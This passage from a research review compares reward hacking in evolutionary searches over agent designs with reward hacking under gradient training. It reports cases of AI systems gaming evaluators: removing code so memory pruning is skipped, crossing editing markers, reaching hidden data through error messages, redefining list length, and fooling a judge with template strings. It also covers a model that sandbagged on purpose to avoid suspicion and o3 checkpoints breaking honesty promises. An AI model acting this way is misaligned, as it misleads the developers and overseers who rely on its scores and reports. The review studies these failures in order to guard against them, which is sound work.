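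Comparing structure helps, but it can't capture what an agent decides while running. One of the designs plans a separate workflow for each task, and the same code produced seven different workflow shapes across 28 tasks. Structural distance predicted differences in score no better than the text measures did. Noise in the scores may partly explain this weak prediction, since each search set had only 28 tasks.

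A more useful measure of edit size would be the share of tasks whose outcome changes, compared with a rerun of the unedited agent. But this would miss edits that leave the agent passing the same tests by different means.

### What the proposer can edit

Letting the search edit more of an agent's design can produce better agents. Yu and colleagues varied which parts the search could edit and tested the results on 60 held-out tasks. The starting design produced code that was both functional and secure on 43.3% of them. The figure was 40.0% when the search could edit only the tools, 48.3% when it could edit only the written advice and control logic, and 58.3% when it could edit all of these. Restricting the proposer to one part of an agent may therefore rule out real improvements.

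The danger comes from edits to code that the evaluator relies on. Such edits appeared in two of the cache search's four runs, each with 500 iterations. The programs had to discard 88% of a model's working memory while the model answered questions about long texts. In those two runs, the winning program scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full memory. The researchers found this suspiciously close and discovered that both programs had lost the same five characters of code and kept all of the memory.

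With the missing characters restored, the two winners scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing method in the same comparison scored 70.6. One winner was slightly worse than existing work and the other was close to useless, though both had appeared to compress with almost no loss. The score of 27.0 may reflect a further effect of the exploit. A program that keeps everything gets the same score however badly it ranks the pieces, so selection no longer removes bad ranking formulas.

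In a later run of 1,500 iterations, the researchers tried to limit what the proposer could edit. They put the ranking formula between two markers that labelled it as editable and left the function that selects the pieces outside. At iteration 1,073, the search found a sound program that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the memory, close to the 91.2 of the best program from the whole project. By iteration 1,264, a new program had the top score of 95.6, but the proposer had edited the selection function outside the markers and removed the same five characters.

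Nothing enforced the markers. The default prompt of OpenEvolve, the search tool, did not mention them, and the code that applied the edits did not check whether an edit fell between them. The search did not keep the sound program after the exploit displaced it, so the researchers went back and reported the program from iteration 1,073 as the run's result. They describe the result as only suggestive because two companion runs stalled and only this one finished.

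They estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers. That would have blocked the long run's exploit but not the two earlier ones, where the selection function was open to editing. Counting the returned pieces would have blocked all three. Checking the output is therefore the stronger protection here, though someone has to think of the right check.

Even a firmly enforced boundary doesn't prevent every failure. Harmony Harness restores its scoring files after each edit, but insecure code still received the perfect scores described earlier because the candidates never needed to change those files.

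### What the proposer knows

Knowing more about a task can help a proposer without giving it a way to exploit the evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a program search that differed only in whether the proposer could run its own experiments between evaluations. In two scheduling and packing tasks, the proposer knew how the test cases were generated but could not see the ones used for scoring. For all three models tested, the version with experiments found programs that did better on both the hidden cases and fresh ones.

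Knowledge of the evaluator is riskier, and it can leak through ordinary error messages. The version without experiments was supposed to have no direct access to the training data, but in an earlier run an error message revealed a file path inside the evaluator, and a candidate used it to find the data. This would have undermined the comparison, because that version was meant to show how well a search does without analyzing the data.

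Peng and colleagues then limited the error messages to the type of error and its location in the candidate's own code, with an explanation only when the evaluator itself rejected the program. They repeated the affected runs. Agents still tried to reach hidden data in the final runs, but an audit found no successful attempt. The candidates ran as ordinary programs on the host machine without a sandbox, so the protection relied on rules and later inspection. The proposer that read raw grader output in Harmony Harness could similarly learn what the evaluator would accept.

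A proposer can also exploit an evaluator it cannot edit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but reward hacking was still a frequent problem. One mathematician said the system had invented its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length."

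A Python program can define its own list type and choose what length it reports. An evaluator that relies on this number can therefore get a false answer even though its own code is intact. The false prices in Cloudcast worked similarly, because the evaluator relied on data the candidate supplied. A proposer doesn't need to see the scoring code to try this, since the problem description may make it obvious that length matters. The evaluator can guard against this by copying the answer into an ordinary list and counting the items.

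Bäuerle and colleagues gave users a critique agent, a language model that checks an experiment's set-up before the search starts. Its prompt lists exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had seen during development. The researchers report that the agent was good at spotting common loopholes in advance, but exploits still often appeared during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

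Such a check will probably miss some exploits, because it looks for known patterns in the set-up before the search writes thousands of new programs. The researchers didn't count how many loopholes the critique caught or missed, and they acknowledge having limited evidence that their aids work. Users often started with short runs, closed any loopholes they found in the results and restarted. They relied more on pictures of the mathematical objects than on the code, which could run to more than 1,000 lines.

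Giving a search more guidance can create new loopholes. In one user's problem, most changes left the score unchanged, so the search had almost nothing to guide it. The user and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed adding partial credit, although the user pointed out that a 99% solution was very different from a complete one. With partial credit, the score reflects small edits, but it also rewards near-misses that may be worthless. The team member suggested a high penalty for whatever was missing, so that complete solutions would still rank first.

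### Does a more capable proposer find more exploits?

None of the studies covered here tested this by running the same search with stronger and weaker proposers and counting the exploits. Huang and colleagues did compare proposers. They had nine models improve the same starting design while keeping the model inside the agent fixed. Gains on held-out tasks ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points, so the choice of proposer clearly matters for real improvement, but they measured only scores and did not count exploits.

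The comparisons of exploits within program searches are too small or too confounded to show how mutation strength changes the risk. Oved and colleagues found too few scheduling exploits to compare their two proposers reliably. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, the detector flagged programs from the stronger of two models and none from the cheaper one, but each setting had only two runs, and another model judged which programs to flag.

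The cache search paper suggests the opposite pattern. It recommends a proposer that reasons before it answers, which it expects to be more likely to respect an editing boundary that the software doesn't enforce. The paper's long run used a model with reasoning turned off, and that model crossed the boundary at least twice. The study did not repeat the run with a stronger model, so this remains a plausible guess.

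Tests of individual agents also point both ways. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on held-out tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never reached zero. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games and remembered earlier ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exploited planted flaws, while Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. The three often needed several games to discover a flaw, and then almost always used it again. A proposer that reads an archive of past attempts has a similar opportunity to learn about flaws.

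Training may matter as much as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. Their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures. The review does not infer a general effect of model size from comparisons like these, because models also differ in their training, prompts and architecture. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of training and capability, since the extra training may also have made R1-Zero more capable.

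A stronger proposer could find more exploits and still make the search safer on some tasks. If it also writes much better honest candidates, an exploit worth a few points is less likely to get the top score. This would not have helped in the cache search, where a program that kept everything scored higher than any honest program that discarded 88% of the memory. A modest fall in the exploit rate would not protect a long search either. If a better proposer halved the rate from one candidate in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the chance of at least one exploit among 1,000 independent candidates would fall only from 63% to 39%.

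## How does this differ from reward hacking under gradient training?

Gradient training can exploit the same flawed tests as an agent search, but it does so by changing the model's weights. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt several times and a grader scores each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers that score above the average for that prompt slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. Over many steps, the model can learn to exploit the grader.

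### How an exploit takes hold

Suppose one answer in 10,000 gets full marks through a loophole, and honest answers do worse. An agent search needs to find such a candidate only once, because it then stores that candidate and ranks it first. In gradient training, a single exploit makes similar answers only slightly more common. With 128 answers per step, the first exploit would appear after about 78 steps on average, and other updates could undo its effect before the next exploit appeared. But an exploit that is reinforced repeatedly can spread quickly. If every step raised its odds by 10%, it would go from one answer in 10,000 to half of all answers in about 97 steps.

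The two methods also assign credit differently. A search usually gives one score to a whole design and keeps everything in the winner, including code that contributed nothing. A proposer that reads the logs can try to work out which parts helped. GRPO also gives each answer a single score, but the update applies that score to every token in the answer. Over many answers, the tokens that regularly accompany high scores gain the most probability.

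| | Search over agent designs | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Code, prompts, tools and control logic | The model's weights |
| What gets the credit | A whole candidate | Every token of an answer, averaged over many answers |
| Where the exploit is | In the text of one or more candidates | Spread across the weights |
| Can someone read it? | Yes, though the code may be long | Only indirectly, through behaviour, written reasoning or internal activations |
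| What happens after a repair to the evaluator | Rescoring removes the exploit's advantage at once | The exploit stays until further training removes it |
| What limits departure from the start | Number of candidates, rounds of editing, permitted edits | Number and size of updates, and any penalty for departing |

The most important practical difference is in how developers can repair the effects of a faulty grader. When Oved and colleagues corrected the transaction scorer, they could rescore the existing programs and recover most runs without searching again. Repairing a grader during training changes only future rewards, so the model keeps the habits it has already learned. Further training weakens those habits only if they come up in the new training tasks. Developers can return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), but they lose everything useful the model learned after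 it.

Searches have a weaker version of the same problem. In three of the audited runs, rescoring left no sound program. Being able to read a design doesn't help if no one reads it, or if the fault lies in how the frozen model responds to a prompt that looks harmless.

### How far best-of-n can depart from its source

Researchers often measure how far an optimised model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the original distribution over outputs and $\pi$ is the new one,

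$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on outputs that were rare under $\pi_0$.

For best-of-n, the calculation is short. Take a candidate that outscores a fraction $u$ of everything the source could produce. It is $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely to be the winner of $n$ draws as to be a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

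$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives a divergence of about 3.6 nats for 100 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. These are upper limits, because the true divergence is lower when candidates can tie, as they often do on pass rates.

The ratio $nu^{n-1}$ is more informative about exploits than the divergence, because it can never exceed $n$. If the proposer would write an exploit once in a million independent draws, a search over 1,000 candidates will select that exploit at most 0.1% of the time, however high it scores. Gradient training has no such limit, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

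An agent search that edits its own winners doesn't have this ceiling either. The formula assumes that all $n$ candidates are independent draws from one fixed source, but after the first selection, the proposer edits a design that already scored well. Suppose an exploit needs three separate edits, each of which raises the score, and the proposer makes the next one needed in 1% of candidates. If all three edits had to appear together in a single draw, a search of 1,000 candidates would find the exploit about 0.1% of the time. A greedy search of the same size that keeps each edit as it appears would find it 99.7% of the time.

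Repeated selection also raises the limit on the divergence. In a search with 20 rounds of five candidates, where each round's winner becomes the next parent, each round can add up to 0.81 nats. The total can reach 16.2 nats, measured against a proposer that makes 20 edits in a row without selection. A single best-of-100 uses the same number of candidates but is limited to 3.6 nats. The maximum ratio rises from 100 to $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion. Real searches will usually stay far below these limits, but the best-of-n formula doesn't guarantee this.

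### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

The classic comparison of the two methods is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against learned scorers called reward models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and used these as the flawed proxies.

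They found that true quality $R$, as judged by the large model, followed a simple curve for each method. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha'-\beta'\log d).$$

The $\alpha$ terms describe the early gain, and the $\beta$ terms describe the later loss from optimising too hard. Each method has its own values for these terms. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

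On both curves, quality rises, peaks and then falls. It returns to its starting level at four times the divergence where it peaked for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. But quadrupling the divergence with best-of-n takes far more samples. If quality peaked at 1,000 samples, the formula implies that losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve similar changes in quality. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original model, whereas each reinforcement learning step builds on the last, so its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the proxy score, so the slower decline in quality per nat under reinforcement learning doesn't show that it is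 less prone to Goodhart effects. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy score and true quality at first but later reached a higher peak of true quality.

A larger model did not exploit the proxy more. Two models from 2022, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, reached their best true quality at almost the same divergence and had similar gaps between proxy and true scores, though the larger one had less to gain. This seems to conflict with Rajan's finding that a newer model exploited the tests on more than twice as many tasks, but Rajan asked the models to find exploits, and the 2022 models were too weak to reason about a grader.

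These best-of-n curves are a poor guide to agent searches. They show a smooth decline under a learned scorer, but a loophole in a test suite can cause a sudden jump, as when a schedule with three transactions outscored every complete schedule. Best-of-n also lacks the repeated editing that makes an agent search resemble training.

### When a small divergence hides a large change

Developers often limit the KL divergence during training to keep a model close to its starting point. That limit can fail if the reward has a heavy tail, the condition behind the catastrophic Goodhart effect of Kwa and colleagues. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine why and propose a replacement in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*.

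Suppose training raises the probability of one useless output from one in a billion to 1% and keeps the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same. That output is now 10 million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from choosing the better of two samples. If the proxy reward for that output is large enough, the average proxy reward rises sharply while the model stays within a tight KL limit.

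The replacement is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give large ratios more weight. With the Rényi divergence of order 2, the same change measures 11.5 nats. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model through particular tokens, limits based on higher-order Rényi divergences kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL limits did.

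Best-of-n could not have made this change, because it can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$. But a heavy tail still affects how high its winning scores get. Zhang and colleagues show that the best of $n$ rewards grows no faster than a multiple of $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for tails like those of the normal distribution and less than 1 for heavy ones. Between 100 and 1,000 candidates, this term grows by 22% at $\theta=2$ and by 125% at $\theta=0.5$. The result limits the score but doesn't show how much of it reflects real quality.

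Gui and colleagues concentrate on true quality. They use the term inference-time reward hacking for a fall in quality that comes purely from drawing more samples while the weights stay the same. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of candidates that outscore a fraction $u$ of the rest, the winner's expected quality is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

At $n=64$, the top 1% of scores receive almost half the weight in this average. $V$ provably changes direction no more often than $Q$ does, which generalises the earlier condition under which extra candidates do no harm.

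In a mathematics experiment, quality fell when a reward model saw only the answers, not the questions. The best number of samples dropped from 64 to 4, and by 256 samples, accuracy was 6 points below its peak. Masking the question while keeping the usual format largely removed the fall, so the missing information alone doesn't explain it. A developer can easily correct the problem by drawing fewer samples, whereas a model that has trained too long against a flawed grader needs an earlier checkpoint or more training.

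### Traits that spread with the winners

The mathematics of selection in biology applies to both methods. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how any measurable trait changes when a model trains. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in an output, $T$ its average, and $\omega$ the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. Then

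$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance is the effect of selection, because a trait becomes more common when the outputs that have it gain probability. The last term covers changes in the trait itself. This is the Price equation from biology, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

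For best-of-n, $\omega$ is $nu^{n-1}$. If the trait is being an exploit and exploits occupy the top fraction $p$ of scores, the equation gives exploits a share of $1-(1-p)^n$ among winners, which is the earlier formula for the chance that a rare exploit wins. In gradient training, $\omega$ stays close to 1 at each step, but the effect accumulates across steps.

An agent search with mutation also needs the second term. In that term, $\omega$ is a parent's share of the offspring compared with the average, and $\Delta s$ is the change the proposer makes when it edits the parent. These edits can introduce an exploit that no parent had. For traits of a model's outputs, the term is zero because a given answer has the same traits whichever version of the model writes it.

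The equation matters for safety because a trait can spread even if the reward function doesn't include it. Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer from "another person", but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation closely tracked this change.

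They call such a trait a hitchhiker, although here following the suggestion could itself raise reward. The suggestion was right half the time, while a random guess among the four options would be right a quarter of the time, so a model that struggled with the arithmetic could earn more by copying. Their simulation with 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs gives a clearer example. The trait had no effect on reward but was correlated with quality, and it became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

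Agent designs can pick up useless features even more easily than gradient-trained models. When a search copies a winning design, the offspring inherit every useless function and odd instruction in it, even if those were never linked to quality in other designs. However, someone can delete an unneeded function from a design and rerun the tests, while there is no comparable way to remove a learned behavior from a model's weights.

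### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of a trained agent that learned to fool its grader. In this benchmark, agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. A verifier compares each action that changes something with a correct solution, using ordinary code to check exact details, such as the identity of an email, and a language-model judge to assess the wording of messages.

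The researchers used the first version of this verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. In search tasks, where only the final answer counts, the agent learned to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. One message that was supposed to name the contact with the most calendar events contained only nested template commands, but the judge passed it. The researchers then added a general check on message style, which stopped this exploit in later experiments.

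In an ordinary test on 450 human-labelled runs, 99% of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a judge that relied on a language model alone. The runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so they might not include a trick that an agent discovers only by training against its judge. Similarly, checking an evaluator on a few starting designs may not reveal tricks that appear only later in a long search.

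An agent search could select the same trick with frozen weights. The proposer might add an instruction to end every message with template code, or a function that appends it, and the search would keep the change if the judge accepted it. A reader would then find the trick in the prompt or code, whereas in the trained agent it became visible only when the agent used it.

### Models that side with their grader

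Training can also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the original exploit, as in the Anthropic study mentioned earlier (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues interpret such findings as a sign that the models came to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

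To test whether a model responds to what it believes the grader rewards, researchers briefly train two copies of it on invented documents. One copy's documents claim that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the two copies then behave differently, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader.

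They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

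Reward hacking seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Changing those beliefs shifted behaviour by 86 points on average in versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests during training, compared with 33 points in the ordinary model.

The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

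One candidate is the variety of training environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one is reinforced in a tenth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all ten.

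In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are varied enough. Varied tasks could have a similar effect on a search over agent designs. They would penalise a design that hard-codes the answers to one benchmark, but not one that exploits something all the tasks share, such as a score file that every candidate can overwrite.

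The rest of this evidence only partly applies when the weights stay frozen. An exploit in a scheduling program can't make the model less honest when it writes an email, because the two tasks share only the model, which the search hasn't changed. But a design can include a general instruction. A prompt that tells the model to give the grader whatever it checks for would affect every task the agent does.

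How strongly such an instruction affects a model depends on the model's earlier training. The results for o3 suggest that a model can react very differently to different beliefs about its grader, so a search might select a sentence about grading simply because the model responds to it. The sentence could also improve behaviour, as the reminder about a hidden test may have done in AIDE². But the researchers changed o3's beliefs through training, because models may distrust a claim about grading in a prompt or treat it as a test, so their results don't show how much effect a prompt alone would have.

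### A population method that changes weights

It would help to separate the effect of selecting from a population from the effect of changing weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, come closest, because they used a population method to train language models. In each round, they made 30 copies of a model, added random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies. They then moved the original weights $w$ towards the noise that had worked best:

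$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the copy's score relative to the others and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The researchers compared the evolution strategy with GRPO on a reward that was easy to exploit. The models answered short questions, and the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. With no KL penalty or a very small one, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few nonsense symbols instead of words. Models trained with the evolution strategy, which used no KL penalty, received a similar reward and never did this. A larger penalty stopped the GRPO models from doing it.

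Qiu and colleagues argue that an evolution strategy is less prone to reward hacking than gradient training mainly because it optimises the average reward of a neighbourhood of models. An exploit that depends on exact weights raises that average only slightly if most nearby models don't reproduce it. However, they acknowledge that the reasons the two methods differ need more study. The sample is also small. Their main comparison had four runs in each of two settings, and if the true rate of hacking were 31%, all eight runs would still be clean about 5% of the time.

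Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't make agent searches safer, because an evolution strategy averages over its population, while an agent search keeps individual winners. A fragile exploit that works only with one exact piece of code can get the top score, and the search will store that code. Averaging also makes the evolution strategy closely related to gradient training, since its update estimates the gradient of the average reward around the current weights.

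None of the studies cited here tested both a search over agent designs and gradient training against the same flawed evaluator. The 2022 comparison used the same reward models for both methods, but its search was best-of-n, which picks among candidates without editing them. Qiu and colleagues also used a single reward for both methods, but both methods changed weights. We therefore don't know which approach would exploit a given loophole more often for the same amount of computation.

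### What a trained proposer brings to a search

In practice, the two mechanisms work together. The proposer's weights stay fixed during a search, but gradient training shaped them beforehand, often on coding tasks with tests much like those in the search. If some of those tests had loopholes, the proposer may have learned to look for them.

Højmark and colleagues collected several examples of models that do look at how they are graded. One o3 checkpoint found a hidden grading file in its working environment and added irrelevant text processing to its code because the file checked for it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed their grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42%. A developer who searched only a proposer's written reasoning for mentions of the grader could therefore miss some exploits.

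Training and selection multiply each other's effects. Suppose an untrained proposer writes a certain exploit in one of every million candidates, and flawed training raises the rate to one in a thousand. In a search of 100 independent candidates, the chance that the exploit appears rises from 0.01% to 9.5%. If the exploit always gets the top score, the search after training selects it about 95,000 times as often as the untrained proposer would write it in a single candidate. Neither step looks alarming alone, since 99.9% of the trained proposer's candidates don't contain the exploit and the search is small.

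A capable proposer could also make exploits harder to spot. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model, which accessed the correct labels for a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The researchers in the cache search noticed the exploit because its score was implausibly close to that of a model with its full memory. A proposer that held its scores down would pass that kind of check, though it would have to keep them high enough to beat candidates without exploits.

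Exploits can also move in the other direction, from programs into weights. Developers train models on code that passed its tests, and Rajan found patches in one such data set that passed only by detecting the test. If developers add a search's winning programs to their training data, the next model could learn any exploits in them. Deleting a program from the archive would then not remove its exploit from the model.
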